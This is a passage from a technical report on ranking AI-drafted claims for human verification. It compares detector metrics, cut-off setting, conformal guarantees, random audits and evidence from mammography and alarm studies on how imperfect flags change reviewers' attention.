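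Two extreme, invented checks show how large the effect can be. Check A ranks 30 fabrications above every correct claim and the other ten below 288 correct claims. Check B ranks all 40 fabrications together, just below 72 correct claims. With either check, a fabrication has on average 72 of the 360 correct claims above it, so both have an AUROC of 0.80. In her first 60 verifications, the officer finds 30 fabrications with check A and none with check B. If she had time for 112, she would find 30 with check A and all 40 with check B.

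Researchers disagree about what should replace AUROC when errors are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, favour measures based on precision. In one of their examples, which has 20 items, a classifier's accuracy stays at 60% when the share of positives drops from half to a quarter, but its precision falls from 60% to 33%. McDermott and colleagues object that rarity alone is no reason to prefer the area under the precision-recall curve. In their view, the choice depends on how people will use the scores and how serious each kind of mistake is. A reviewer with a fixed amount of time doesn't need the area under a curve to compare checks. She can count how many fabrications each check ranks high enough for her to review in that time and how many it ranks too low.

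Both numbers depend on how much the reviewer can read. In *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, the same software caught 26% of the fraud with a review budget of 1% and 69% with 20%. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), which concerns alarms in industrial plants, sets a false-positive limit before any results are examined and reports the true-positive rate at that limit. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a false-positive rate of 1% produces about 29 false alarms a day, and 0.1% produces about three. The BNY team's limits of 1% to 15% served the same purpose for fabrications.

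Research on fabrications still relies heavily on AUROC. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that covers 16 detection methods, uses it as the primary measure. A detector with a high AUROC can still leave reviewers with many false alerts to check. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a detector with an AUROC of 0.88 raised 12 false alerts for every true one at a 2% base rate.

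An office with a quality target can instead ask how much review reaching it takes. A medical study, *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), measured this for 136 patients whose drug treatments a language model had sorted into successive lines of therapy. Clinicians reduced the remaining error to 5% after reviewing 63 patients in the order set by the study's queue, compared with an average of 112 in random order. For the officer, a target of 5% means leaving no more than 20 fabrications in the 400 claims. She would reach it after verifying about 200 claims chosen at random, or about 50 of the flagged claims.

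### A screening test on 1,161 peer reviews

In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on material where errors are naturally rare. They searched 1,161 reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, for statements that the reviewed paper did not support. Twenty reviews (1.7%) contained such a statement.

They trained their own detector, a version of the open model Qwen3-32B, on another conference's reviews, in which a language model had planted errors. It flagged 272 of the 1,161 reviews, including all 20 with known errors. Claude Opus 4.7, a leading commercial model given only instructions, flagged 20 reviews.

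| | Trained Qwen3-32B | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with errors flagged | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Sound reviews flagged | 252 of 1,141 | 3 of 1,141 |
| True-positive rate | 100% | 85% |
| False-positive rate | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| Precision | 7.4% | 85% |
| Reviews read per error found | 13.6 | 1.2 |

For an organisation that must find every error, the trained detector cuts the reading by more than three quarters. But someone who uses it instead of Claude reads about 250 more reviews to find three more errors, or 84 reviews for each. The officer could not take on that much extra reading, though a safety board investigating an accident might.

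The trained detector's precision was 87% on a set of NeurIPS reviews, about half of which contained a planted error. It fell to 7.4% on real reviews, mostly because errors were rarer there, although the false-positive rate was also higher. Some false alarms occurred when reviewers quoted exaggerated claims from the paper and the detector flagged them as the reviewers' own errors.

The finding that the detector caught all the errors depends on how Lin and colleagues counted them. Two experts checked the reviews against the papers without seeing any detector's output. This was the right procedure, because if they had read only flagged reviews, they would not have counted any errors in the unflagged ones. But the experts may have missed some errors themselves, since comparing claims with long technical papers is hard, as it was for the TRIVIA+ annotators. Any error that both the experts and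 the detector overlooked is missing from the table.

Some of the 252 false alarms could also be real errors that the experts missed. A separate inspection suggests this was uncommon. Experts examined 200 passages that the trained detector had flagged in a larger set of reviews and confirmed 11 (5.5%) as errors.

Twenty errors are also too few for a precise comparison. A detector that misses 14% of errors in the long run would still catch all 20 about one time in twenty. The detector flags whole reviews, so a reader still has to find the faulty sentence. People submitted these reviews and were responsible for them, so the test is only an indirect guide to drafts by language models.

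### Setting the cut-off on local data

A staff section can choose a cut-off by running the check on old reports whose errors it knows, sorting the claims by score, and counting how many fabrications fall within the top 30, 60 or 90. It can also use the results to estimate the chance of fabrication at a given score. If one in four old claims with SelfCheckGPT scores near 0.6 was fabricated, a score of 0.6 means about a 25% chance of fabrication, not 60%.

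It is hard to collect enough fabrications to measure the true-positive rate precisely. If 10% of claims are fabricated, 400 old claims contain only 40 fabrications, and a measured rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Narrowing the margin to five points takes about 370 fabrications, which means verifying 3,700 claims, or more than 300 hours of work. Planting errors takes less work, but planted errors can be easier or harder to detect than natural ones.

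The section must also decide whether to flag every claim above a fixed score or only the 60 highest-scoring claims. With a fixed score, the number of flags changes from day to day. If the base rate doubled to 20%, the check would flag 80 claims, more than the officer could verify. Always flagging 60 fits her schedule, but the number of flags wouldn't show her that the drafts had become worse. She can stay within her time and still notice worse drafts by keeping the fixed score, recording the number of flags, and reading from the highest score down until her time runs out.

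Tied scores make it harder to control the size of the queue. With five samples, the yes-or-no version of SelfCheckGPT can give only 11 different scores, so moving the cut-off by one step may add dozens of claims at once. Similarly, the fraud software in *Agentic Commerce Bench* gave so many legitimate sessions the highest risk score that no cut-off could block anything while keeping wrongful blocks strictly under 1%.

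### When the model or the subject changes

A cut-off that works on one kind of text can fail on another. Chen and colleagues at Amazon ran SelfCheckGPT with a small GPT-4 model on several datasets and chose the cut-off with the best F1 on each. Precision was 89% on HaluEval and 21% on RAGTruth. Fabrications are less common in RAGTruth (29% of answers, against 50% in HaluEval), but by the formula above, that difference alone would have lowered precision only to about 77%. The rest of the drop must come from differences in the texts and their errors. On RAGTruth, the chosen cut-off classified only 36% of answers correctly, because it flagged so many that contained no fabrications.

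A model's scores can change when its settings change. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, studied temperature and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. They set cut-offs for eight small models on a multiple-choice test so that the set of answers the software kept would include the right one 90% of the time. With the settings unchanged, the set included the right answer 90.2% of the time on average. When they changed the settings after choosing the cut-offs, the average fell to 63.9%.

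These figures come from one deployment configuration, and Doula and Mühlhäuser found that other mismatches did little harm or even made the software more cautious than necessary. Since nobody could predict the direction of the effect without testing, an office that runs an open-weight model on its own machines should repeat the test after changing such settings. Users of a commercial portal may never learn that the settings have changed.

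The officer's verifications give some warning of a change without extra work. If 40% of flagged claims used to be fabrications and now only 15% are, either the drafts have improved or the scores have shifted. But her results from flagged claims cannot show whether more fabrications are being missed.

### Cut-offs with a statistical guarantee

Conformal methods choose a cut-off that comes with a mathematical guarantee. The version that Sinha tested aims to flag a chosen share of all fabrications. Another version, which *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024) introduced, limits how often a document contains any false claim above the cut-off. For a review queue, it works as follows:

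1. The staff section verifies every claim in 99 old summaries and gives each claim a support score, where higher means better supported.
2. For each summary, it finds the lowest cut-off that would have left no fabrication unflagged. This is the score of the fabrication that looked best supported.
3. It sorts the 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. The rule for n summaries and a permitted failure rate α is to take number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
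4. In new summaries, it flags every claim that scores at or below this cut-off.

The guarantee covers a single new summary, which has at least a 90% chance of containing no unflagged fabrication. If ten summaries each had exactly a 90% chance, independently of one another, all ten would be free of unflagged fabrications only about 35% of the time. Verifying the 99 summaries used to set the cut-off, at 40 claims each, also takes 330 hours.

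Flagging every claim would satisfy this guarantee. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, studied software that deletes low-scoring claims instead of sending them to a reviewer. At strict targets, it deleted many true claims and sometimes left nothing. The equivalent for the officer is a queue containing nearly the whole draft.

The method assumes that the old and new summaries are exchangeable, meaning they are so alike statistically that shuffling them together would make no difference. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024), a survey, calls this assumption unrealistic for many language tasks. It describes a weaker guarantee for when the assumption fails, which lowers the promised 90% according to how much the old and new data differ. An office would rarely know how much they differ.

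*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, a University of Wisconsin paper, reports two experiments that broke the assumption. The first set the cut-off using claims by GPT-4 and applied it to answers by a small Qwen model. The share of answers without false claims could then fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics questions. The second replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and the share dropped sharply. Adding enough of these false claims to the calibration data restored the target but left many more answers empty, because the scorers could not tell the new false claims from true ones and only a cut-off that removed nearly all claims could meet the target.

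A guarantee can also hold on average but fail for one subject. Suppose 90% of summaries concern logistics and 10% concern foreign politics. If 95% of the logistics summaries and 45% of the political ones contain no unflagged fabrication, the overall figure is 90%. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* acknowledges this limitation. Setting a separate cut-off for each subject would avoid it, but would require verifying a separate set of old summaries for each.

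### Weighting by the consequence of an error

So far, every fabrication has counted the same, although a wrong weight limit can put a convoy at risk and a wrong inspection date probably cannot. If p is the chance that a claim is fabricated and L is the loss if a reviewer misses it, then p × L is the expected loss from leaving the claim unverified. A weight limit with a 20% chance of being fabricated, where a mistake would take 40 hours to repair, has an expected loss of eight hours. A date with a 60% chance of being fabricated and a loss of half an hour has an expected loss of 18 minutes, so the weight limit should come first in the queue despite its lower score.

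The officer can use the same rule to decide when to stop. If verifying a claim takes five minutes and a missed fabrication wastes two hours on average, a claim is worth verifying whenever p is above 5/120, or 4.2%. In the example with a 10% base rate, 4.7% of the unflagged claims are fabrications, so they are still worth verifying, and the officer skips them only because she has run out of time.

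Estimating L for every claim is impractical, so a commander might instead order staff to verify every claim of certain kinds, such as coordinates and weight limits. Suppose that 30 of the 400 claims are of these kinds and three of those are fabricated. The officer verifies all 30, then uses her remaining 30 verifications on other flagged claims and finds about 12 more fabrications, for a total of 15. If she had followed the flags alone, she would have found 24, including about 1.8 of the three critical ones. She therefore catches 1.2 more critical errors but misses about ten more ordinary ones, which is worthwhile only if a critical error does more than eight times as much harm as an ordinary one.

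*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) compared two queues at a review budget of 20%, one ranked by the risk of error and the other by the value of reviewing each item. Ranking by review value clearly improved one of three measures, made another worse by about as much, and barely changed the third. Someone has to decide which errors matter before choosing between such queues.

### Combining checks whose misses overlap

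The three kinds of check look for different signs of fabrication, so using them together should help, but how much depends on whether they miss the same claims. Suppose each check has a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 10% on the officer's 400 claims, and that their false alarms are independent. The table gives average counts for the case where their misses are also independent and the case where all three checks miss the same 12 fabrications, perhaps because every model makes the same error and the false wording differs from the source by one small word.

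| Claims flagged by | Fabrications, independent misses | Fabrications, overlapping misses | Correct claims, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or three checks | 25.9 | 26.4 | 10.1 |
| One check | 11.5 | 1.5 | 87.5 |
| No check | 2.6 | 12.1 | 262.4 |

The three checks work best when the officer starts with the claims that at least two of them flag. More than 70% of these 36 or so claims are fabricated, compared with 40% of those flagged by a single check. If she spends her remaining verifications on claims with one flag, she finds about 29 fabrications if the checks' misses are independent and 27 if they overlap, compared with 24 using a single check.

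Verifying every claim with at least one flag would find about 37 fabrications if the misses are independent and 28 if they aren't. But this takes 125 to 135 verifications, more than twice what she has time for. Within her five hours, the two cases look almost the same. They differ in the claims with no flags, of which 1% are fabrications if the misses are independent and 4.4% if they aren't.

Gains from combining signals can be very small. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) used language models' answers to financial questions and assumed that people could review 20% of them. One queue split that 20% between answers that looked uncertain and answers that a probe of the model's internal activity had flagged as doubtful. The split raised the share of errors caught by only 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. For one Llama model, it also caught only 16% of the errors that the model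 had made confidently, compared with 26% for the probe alone. Reviewing a random 20% of answers would have caught about 20% of those confident errors.

Some teams run the checks in sequence to reduce false alarms. Lin and colleagues suggest passing the trained detector's 272 candidates to a person or a stronger model. A later check cannot recover errors that an earlier one missed, and it may discard real errors that the earlier one caught. If Claude judged the 272 candidates as it had judged the full set, the final list would contain 17 of the 20 errors.

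Disagreement between checks can also direct a reviewer to errors that the main check missed. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes software that answers questions from European heart-disease guidelines and verifies each claim against them. Experts reviewed 100 claims that the verifier had accepted. Of the 11 that a second judge model disputed, three (27.3%) were wrong, compared with two (2.2%) of the 89 drawn at random. With only five errors in total, the exact ratio is uncertain, but errors were clearly more common among the disputed claims.

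### Checking some unflagged claims at random

To learn how many fabrications her checks miss, the officer has to verify a random sample of unflagged claims as well as the flagged ones. If she instead picks unflagged claims that look odd to her, her results won't show how common fabrications are among unflagged claims in general.

Suppose she wants to know whether the error rate among unflagged claims is 5% or 1%. If the rate is 5%, the chance of verifying n claims and finding no error is 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% when n reaches 59, so 59 correct claims in a row are good evidence that the rate is under 5%. The "rule of three" gives a quick estimate of this limit. After n verifications without an error, the rate is probably no higher than 3/n. *Agentic Commerce Bench* uses the rule to report 0 false alarms in 80 cases as a rate of at most 3.8%, rather than as zero.

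A sample of 59 is too small, because a good check would often fail the test. Even with an error rate of 1%, the officer would find at least one error in 59 claims about 45% of the time. With a larger sample, the officer can allow a few errors and still tell the two rates apart.

| Unflagged claims verified | Errors allowed | Chance of passing if the rate is 5% | Chance of passing if the rate is 1% | Time needed |
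|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 5% | 55% | 4.9 hours |
| 93 | 1 | 5% | 76% | 7.8 hours |
| 124 | 2 | 5% | 87% | 10.3 hours |
| 181 | 4 | 5% | 96% | 15.1 hours |

The last plan, which is wrong no more than about one time in twenty in either case, takes three times as long as the officer has for a whole briefing. She can spread the work over several briefings by reserving six of her 60 verifications in each for random unflagged claims. On average, she then catches about two fewer fabrications per briefing, because six flagged claims would have yielded 2.4 and six unflagged ones yield 0.3. After 31 briefings, she has the 181 claims she needs. If the drafting model, the check or the subject changes before then, she has to start counting again, because the old results reflect a different error rate.

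The cardiology study shows how much uncertainty a sample of 100 claims leaves. The experts, who worked blind, found five wrong claims. Disputed claims were overrepresented in the sample, so the paper adjusted for this and estimated that 3.2% of the 14,274 claims the verifier accepted were wrong. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 6.7%, or from 95 to 963 errors.

The paper describes the five errors as deviations at the boundaries of a recommendation, not as fabrications. Two answers gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170, and another claim raised a recommendation to a stronger class. All five count as errors under the definition used for the officer's summaries, because the guidelines do not support them. Staff who audit unflagged claims need to agree beforehand whether such near misses are errors, because that decision changes the count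 in this sample from five to zero.

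## How an imperfect warning changes what people look at

The calculations in the previous section count only the errors the officer finds because of flags. She also notices other errors on her own, and flags may make her read the unflagged claims less carefully. If this effect is strong enough, more errors will reach the commander than if the check had never run.

The evidence comes from breast-cancer screening, laboratory tasks that imitate flying a drone, and searches for objects with a head-mounted display. Reviewing text differs from all three in important ways.

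### Acting on a warning and relaxing without one

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting when the system gives a warning, and reliance means taking no precautions while it is silent. One of his examples is a cockpit warning of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. A pilot complies by acting when the warning comes on, and relies on it by not worrying about ice while it is off.

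The officer complies with the check when she verifies a claim it flags, and she relies on the check when she skips an unflagged claim or reads one less closely. A triage check saves time only if she skips something, so reliance is not in itself a fault. It becomes over-reliance when the check misses a fabrication that she would have caught without it.

In theory, compliance should depend on precision, which false alarms lower, and reliance should depend on the share of unflagged claims that are correct, which misses lower. When better drafts lowered the base rate of errors from 10% to 2% in the earlier example, precision fell and unflagged claims became more likely to be correct. A perfectly rational reviewer would therefore have taken the flags less seriously and worried less about the unflagged text.

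### False alarms weaken both responses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two responses are independent. In the study, sponsored by the US Army, 32 students did two tasks at once. They used a joystick to stop a ball from drifting away, and they watched a hard-to-read gauge, pressing a key when its value left a safe range. Half of the 80 scored trials contained such a failure. One group of eight had no aid, and the other three groups had voice alarms of differing quality. The students with alarms knew which kind of mistake their alarm would make. After every trial, the screen flashed green or red to show students whether they had been right.

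| Alarm | Failures caught, of 40 | False alarms, of 40 | Students' accuracy (d′) | Time to report a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 2.61 | 0.88 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 2.04 | 1.91 s |

The measure d′ shows how well the students told failures from normal readings, and higher is better.

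Misses affected the students much as the theory predicts. The miss-prone alarm was always right when it sounded, and the students responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as with the perfect alarm. When it stayed silent, they kept watching the gauge and overlooked only 5% of the failures the alarm missed.

False alarms did more damage than misses. Students whose alarm was prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond even when it was right, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also stopped trusting the alarm when it was silent, though it never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Their joystick errors averaged 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone group and no more than 131 for the other two groups. The gap between the two faulty alarms could be due to chance. But students with the false-alarm-prone version steered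 significantly worse than those with the perfect one even on trials with no alarm and no failure, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. They also detected failures less accurately than students with no aid at all.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses, so people may conclude that the whole system is bad. The alarms may also have distracted people, since the false-alarm-prone group heard 72 and the miss-prone group heard eight. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

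The alarms were also extreme because each made only one kind of mistake, and made it constantly, whereas text checks make both kinds. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked participants' eye movements during simulated drone missions. They also found that frequent false alarms drew participants' gaze back to the gauges, although the study was too small for a firm conclusion. Laboratory studies mostly agree that false alarms weaken reliance but disagree on whether misses weaken compliance.

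If the officer reacts like these students, a run of false alarms will make her slower to act on flags and less willing to trust the unflagged text. Reading that text more closely might catch errors that the check missed, but it would also take time. She would verify fewer flagged claims as a result, just as the students' steering suffered.

### The condition for a net gain

Whether flags reduce the number of errors depends on four quantities:

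- r, the check's true-positive rate
- f, the share of flagged fabrications that the reviewer finds
- u, the share of unflagged fabrications that she finds when other claims carry flags
- b, the share of all fabrications that she would find with no flags anywhere

Flags help only if

r × f + (1 − r) × u > b

The previous section in effect set f to 1 and u to 0. Suppose instead that the reviewer knows the subject well and has time to read all ten summaries and look up whatever seems odd. Without flags, she finds 45% of the 40 fabrications, or 18. With flags, she finds 80% of the flagged fabrications but only 20% of the rest, because she reads the rest less closely. These values are illustrative, and no experiment has measured them for staff reports.

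| | Check flags 60% (r = 0.6) | Check flags 30% (r = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged fabrications found | 19.2 of 24 | 9.6 of 12 |
| Unflagged fabrications found | 3.2 of 16 | 5.6 of 28 |
| Total found with flags | 22.4 | 15.2 |
| Total found without flags | 18 | 18 |

With the weaker check she misses about three more errors than she would with no check, even though each correct flag made her more likely to find the error it marked. She would have no way of noticing this, because she would remember the 9.6 fabrications she found with the check's help but not the seven unflagged ones she would otherwise have spotted.

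The break-even point is

r = (b − u) / (f − u) = 0.25 / 0.60 ≈ 0.42

The invented comparison between two models that shared 24 errors had a true-positive rate of 40%, so it would fall just short.

A reviewer can also lower the break-even point by reading unflagged claims more carefully. At r = 0.3, the flags would do no harm if she still found 30% of the unflagged fabrications. At r = 0.5, she would need to find only 10%. Once r is above about 0.56, r × f exceeds b, so the flags help even if she ignores the unflagged claims.

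The condition counts every fabrication equally and leaves out the correct claims that a reviewer might wrongly change.

### Computer prompts in mammography

Breast screening is a real case in which people did worse with an aid. In the UK, clinicians called film readers examine mammograms and decide whether to recall each woman for further tests. In the early 2000s, software called R2 ImageChecker placed prompts on areas that might show cancer. It averaged about two prompts per case, so most were false alarms.

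An earlier British trial had 50 film readers examine 180 cases, once with prompts and once without. On average, the prompts made no significant difference to the share of cancers the readers recalled or the share of healthy women they didn't recall. But the software missed too few cancers in that trial to show how its misses affect readers. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore put together a harder set of 60 cases for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). Thirty had cancer, and the software had correctly marked only ten of these. Twenty film readers saw the set with prompts. They did unexpectedly badly, so the researchers then showed the same cases without prompts to 19 others.

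| Cancers | Number | Recalled by readers with prompts | Recalled by readers without prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt on the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Prompts only in other places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| No prompts at all | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| All | 30 | 52% | 68% |

The difference was largest for cancers on films with no prompts. None of the 20 readers with prompts recalled either of two such cancers, while six of the 19 readers without prompts recalled one and four recalled the other. A summary with no flags is the officer's equivalent of an unmarked film, and she may be tempted to skip it entirely.

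Some of the cancers may have been impossible to see. Six experienced film readers later re-examined them, knowing where each one was, and Alberdi and colleagues classed six cancers as probably undetectable. With these excluded, readers with prompts recalled 61% of the remaining cancers and readers without prompts recalled 73%, still a significant difference.

A bigger weakness is that the study compared two separate groups. The researchers designed the part without prompts only after seeing the first results, so they couldn't assign film readers to the groups at random. Readers with prompts also recalled fewer healthy women (10% against 14%) and slightly fewer of the cancers that the software had marked correctly. Neither difference was significant, but both would make sense if that group was more reluctant to recall anyone. A difference in qualifications is a less likely explanation, because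 the group with prompts had 12 radiologists and the other had six.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways in which the absence of prompts could have misled film readers. A reader might stop searching an unmarked film too soon, or might notice something ambiguous and take the lack of a prompt as a sign that it was harmless. The software produced so many false prompts that an unmarked film stood out, and the absence of prompts may have seemed more informative than their presence. When healthy women's films had no prompts, readers who used the software correctly decided against recall 94% of the time, compared with 88% for readers without it. The reassurance that led readers to miss cancers probably also spared some healthy women further tests.

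These results supply real values for the net-gain condition. The software marked a third of the cancers, so r is 0.33. Readers with prompts recalled 81% of the marked cancers and about 39% of the others, while readers without prompts recalled 68% overall:

0.33 × 0.81 + 0.67 × 0.39 ≈ 0.53, which is less than 0.68

With these values, the software would have to mark about 69% of the cancers to break even. In the earlier trial it marked between 65% and 73%, depending on the set of cases, and the prompts neither helped nor hurt on average. This agreement may be partly luck. The marked cancers were also easier to detect, since readers without prompts recalled 90% of them and only 57% of the rest. A set with more marked cancers would therefore raise b as well as r. Text checks could have the same problem if they mostly flag errors that a reviewer would notice anyway.

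### Who gains and who loses

A finding of no average effect can hide gains for some people and losses for others. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the trial with 50 film readers. It ranked the readers by skill, measured as the share of cancers recalled minus the share of healthy women recalled, and it ranked the cancers by how many readers missed them without prompts.

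For the 44 less skilled readers, prompts raised the chance of recalling one of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, or about 0.7 more cancers per reader. For the six most skilled, prompts lowered the chance of recalling one of the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points, or about two fewer per reader. Every film reader saw every case with and without prompts, so differences between groups can't explain this result, though they might explain the 2004 study's. But Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after looking at the data, and the larger effect depends on six people, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 26 points for their loss.

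The pattern fits the net-gain condition. Skilled people have a higher b, so they can lose more if they pay less attention to what the aid has missed. A staff section that tests flags only on its newest members could find a benefit that its best analysts would not get.

*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) describes another experiment, in which people judged whether blood in a vessel was flowing or stalled. AI recommendations could make them more accurate, especially those who did poorly alone, and the best performers did about as well as before. People accepted more wrong recommendations from a version of the AI tuned for a high true-positive rate. Raising r can therefore change how people respond to an aid's mistakes, so a staff section shouldn't assume that f and u will stay the same when it changes the cut-off.

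### Cues for military targets

In mammography, the lack of a warning misled people about what they were looking at. A cue can also draw their eyes away from other things. Around 2000, Michelle Yeh, Christopher Wickens and colleagues ran experiments in which participants searched a virtual landscape for military targets while a head-mounted display marked some of the targets. The cues drew participants' attention away from the unmarked targets.

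Even a correct cue can cause the searcher to miss something more important nearby, which is a different problem from a false alarm. In the officer's summaries, a correct flag on an inspection date could distract her from an unflagged weight limit in the next sentence.

More recent displays have similar advantages and risks. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) had 56 people search a room containing 48 objects for one they had seen beforehand. Some searched without help, and others had one of several kinds of cue in a head-mounted display. Searches with cues were fast and accurate, but people sometimes found the cues too compelling when they were wrong. Such cues are still worth having if they are right often enough and a mistake does little harm, but the trade-off is harder to accept if the missed object is a mine.

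### What carries over to text

Mammograms and gauges show the evidence directly. A film reader who looks in the right place may see the cancer, but an officer who reads "30 tonnes" cannot tell that it is wrong unless she knows the bridge or opens the source. She probably finds fewer errors by reading alone than film readers do, so b is lower and she loses less by reading unflagged claims quickly.

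A reviewer who opens the source gets a clearer answer than a film reader gets from a faint shadow. If the source gives 20 tonnes and the model's output gives 30, the lack of a flag is unlikely to persuade her that 30 is right. She should therefore be less likely than the film reader to explain away a suspicious detail when it is a plain fact, though she may still do so with judgements such as "The brigade will probably withdraw." But she is probably more likely never to look, because checking the source takes five minutes.

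The officer also gets much less feedback than Dixon's students did. They learned after every trial whether they had been right, so they soon discovered how often the alarm missed a failure. She learns from working on flagged claims how often the check's flags are correct, but not how often it misses an error.

The film readers show that people may not notice when an aid gets worse. All 20 who saw prompts in the 2004 study had used the software in the earlier trial, where it missed around 30% of cancers. It missed 67% in the new set, and nobody told the readers. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the share of missed cancers had stayed the same, and five found the prompts more useful than before because fewer of them seemed distracting. An office could make the same mistake if a change of drafting model made its check miss more errors while raising fewer flags.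 Verifying a few random unflagged claims in each briefing would help reveal the change.

Errors are also rarer in the officer's task, where 10% of claims are fabrications, than in the experiments, where half of the cases in the 2004 study had cancer and half of Dixon's trials contained a failure. People may search less persistently when they rarely find anything. Alberdi and colleagues warn against applying their figures to ordinary screening because film readers may behave differently in a test with so many cancers. The exact figures from these experiments shouldn't be applied to text. The direction of the effect is more credible, and experiments with marked text can test it more directly.

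### Time pressure

People under pressure check an aid less. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, found that people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. An officer who answers messages and prepares slides while she reviews the summaries is in that position. However, a heavier workload has sometimes made people readier to act on an alarm without making them trust the aid more when it raises no alarm.

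Even if pressure does increase reliance, it also makes unaided review worse. Suppose the officer has time only for her 60 verifications and can't read the rest. If she chose claims at random, she would find about six of the 40 fabrications, so b is 0.15. If she finds 80% of the flagged fabrications and none of the others, a check has to flag only 19% of all the fabrications to break even. If she also had an hour for careful reading, b would be higher and the check would have to flag a larger share.

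Flags are therefore most likely to do net harm when a capable reviewer has time to read everything but reads less because of them. If she doesn't have time to read everything, even a mediocre check is likely to help. A commander who gives the staff more time should ask them to spend some of it on the unflagged text, or the extra time may bring little benefit.

### Judging before seeing the flag

One remedy is to hide the flags until the reviewer has read a summary and marked the claims she doubts. She then can't take the absence of a flag as reassurance while she reads, and her own marks remain when the flags appear.

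Telling people to look first is not enough. The film readers in the 2004 study were told to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the software's output. But they marked suspicious areas on a printout that already showed the prompts, and they did not have to record a decision beforehand.

Ashktorab and colleagues describe stronger evidence from an experiment by Buçinca and co-authors. The experiment tested cognitive forcing functions, steps that interrupt routine thinking at the moment of decision. Some people had to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These steps reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the recommendations did. But users gave the lowest ratings to the versions that worked best, so staff might avoid or switch off a feature that helps them.

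The benefit may be smaller when people work with text. Ashktorab and colleagues had 34 people each complete eight tasks writing customer-support answers from a document. An AI suggested answers, some of which contained fabrications. In one condition people wrote their own answer before seeing the suggestion, in another they read the document first, and a third used highlighting. These steps improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the harm the fabrications caused. People often wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's text to it, even when the two contradicted each other.

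That result applies only partly here, because a flag doesn't give the officer an alternative answer to paste into the summary. But it shows that the final text can be wrong even when the reviewer's first judgement was correct. If the officer has marked a weight limit as doubtful and then sees that the check did not flag it, she might drop her objection. Requiring her to verify every claim she marked, whatever the check's result, would prevent this.

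*Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* describes a different compromise, in which film readers could select a place on the image to see the software's finding there, if it had one. A check on text could similarly reveal a claim's score only when the officer asks for it. This would keep the check from steering her attention, but also from pointing her to a fabrication she has overlooked.

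The main drawback of a first reading is the time it takes the officer. Reading 400 claims at 15 seconds each takes 100 minutes, as long as 20 verifications. To see whether this is worthwhile, suppose that she marks 45% of the fabrications and 10% of the correct claims as doubtful, and that her marks are independent of the check's flags. She then verifies the claims with both a mark and a flag, followed by those with only a flag and then those with only a mark. Without the first reading, she verifies the flagged claims and then random unflagged ones. The comparison assumes that she recognises every fabrication she verifies and finds none in any other way.

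| Time available | Fabrications found with flags only | Fabrications found when she judges first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 24 | 18 |
| 10 hours | 27 | 31 |

If she has five hours, judging first means she finds about six fewer fabrications, because she has time for only 40 verifications instead of 60. If she has ten hours, she can verify every claim that she doubted or the check flagged, and she finds about four more. The gain would be smaller if she mostly doubted claims that the check had also flagged.

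With only five hours, she could hide the flags for two of the ten summaries. Reading those 80 claims first would take 20 minutes, as long as verifying four claims. If someone later verified every claim in a few summaries she had read with the flags hidden and a few she had read with them showing, the office could also compare how many unflagged fabrications she noticed in each group and see whether the flags were making her less careful.

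## Experiments with highlighted text

Several research teams have given people machine-written text with suspect passages highlighted and measured how they worked with it. Highlighting doubtful words serves the same purpose as flagging a doubtful claim, so these experiments are closer to the officer's work than studies of mammograms or gauges are. Few of them tested whether people missed more errors in the unhighlighted text.

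### Twenty-four translators, four conditions

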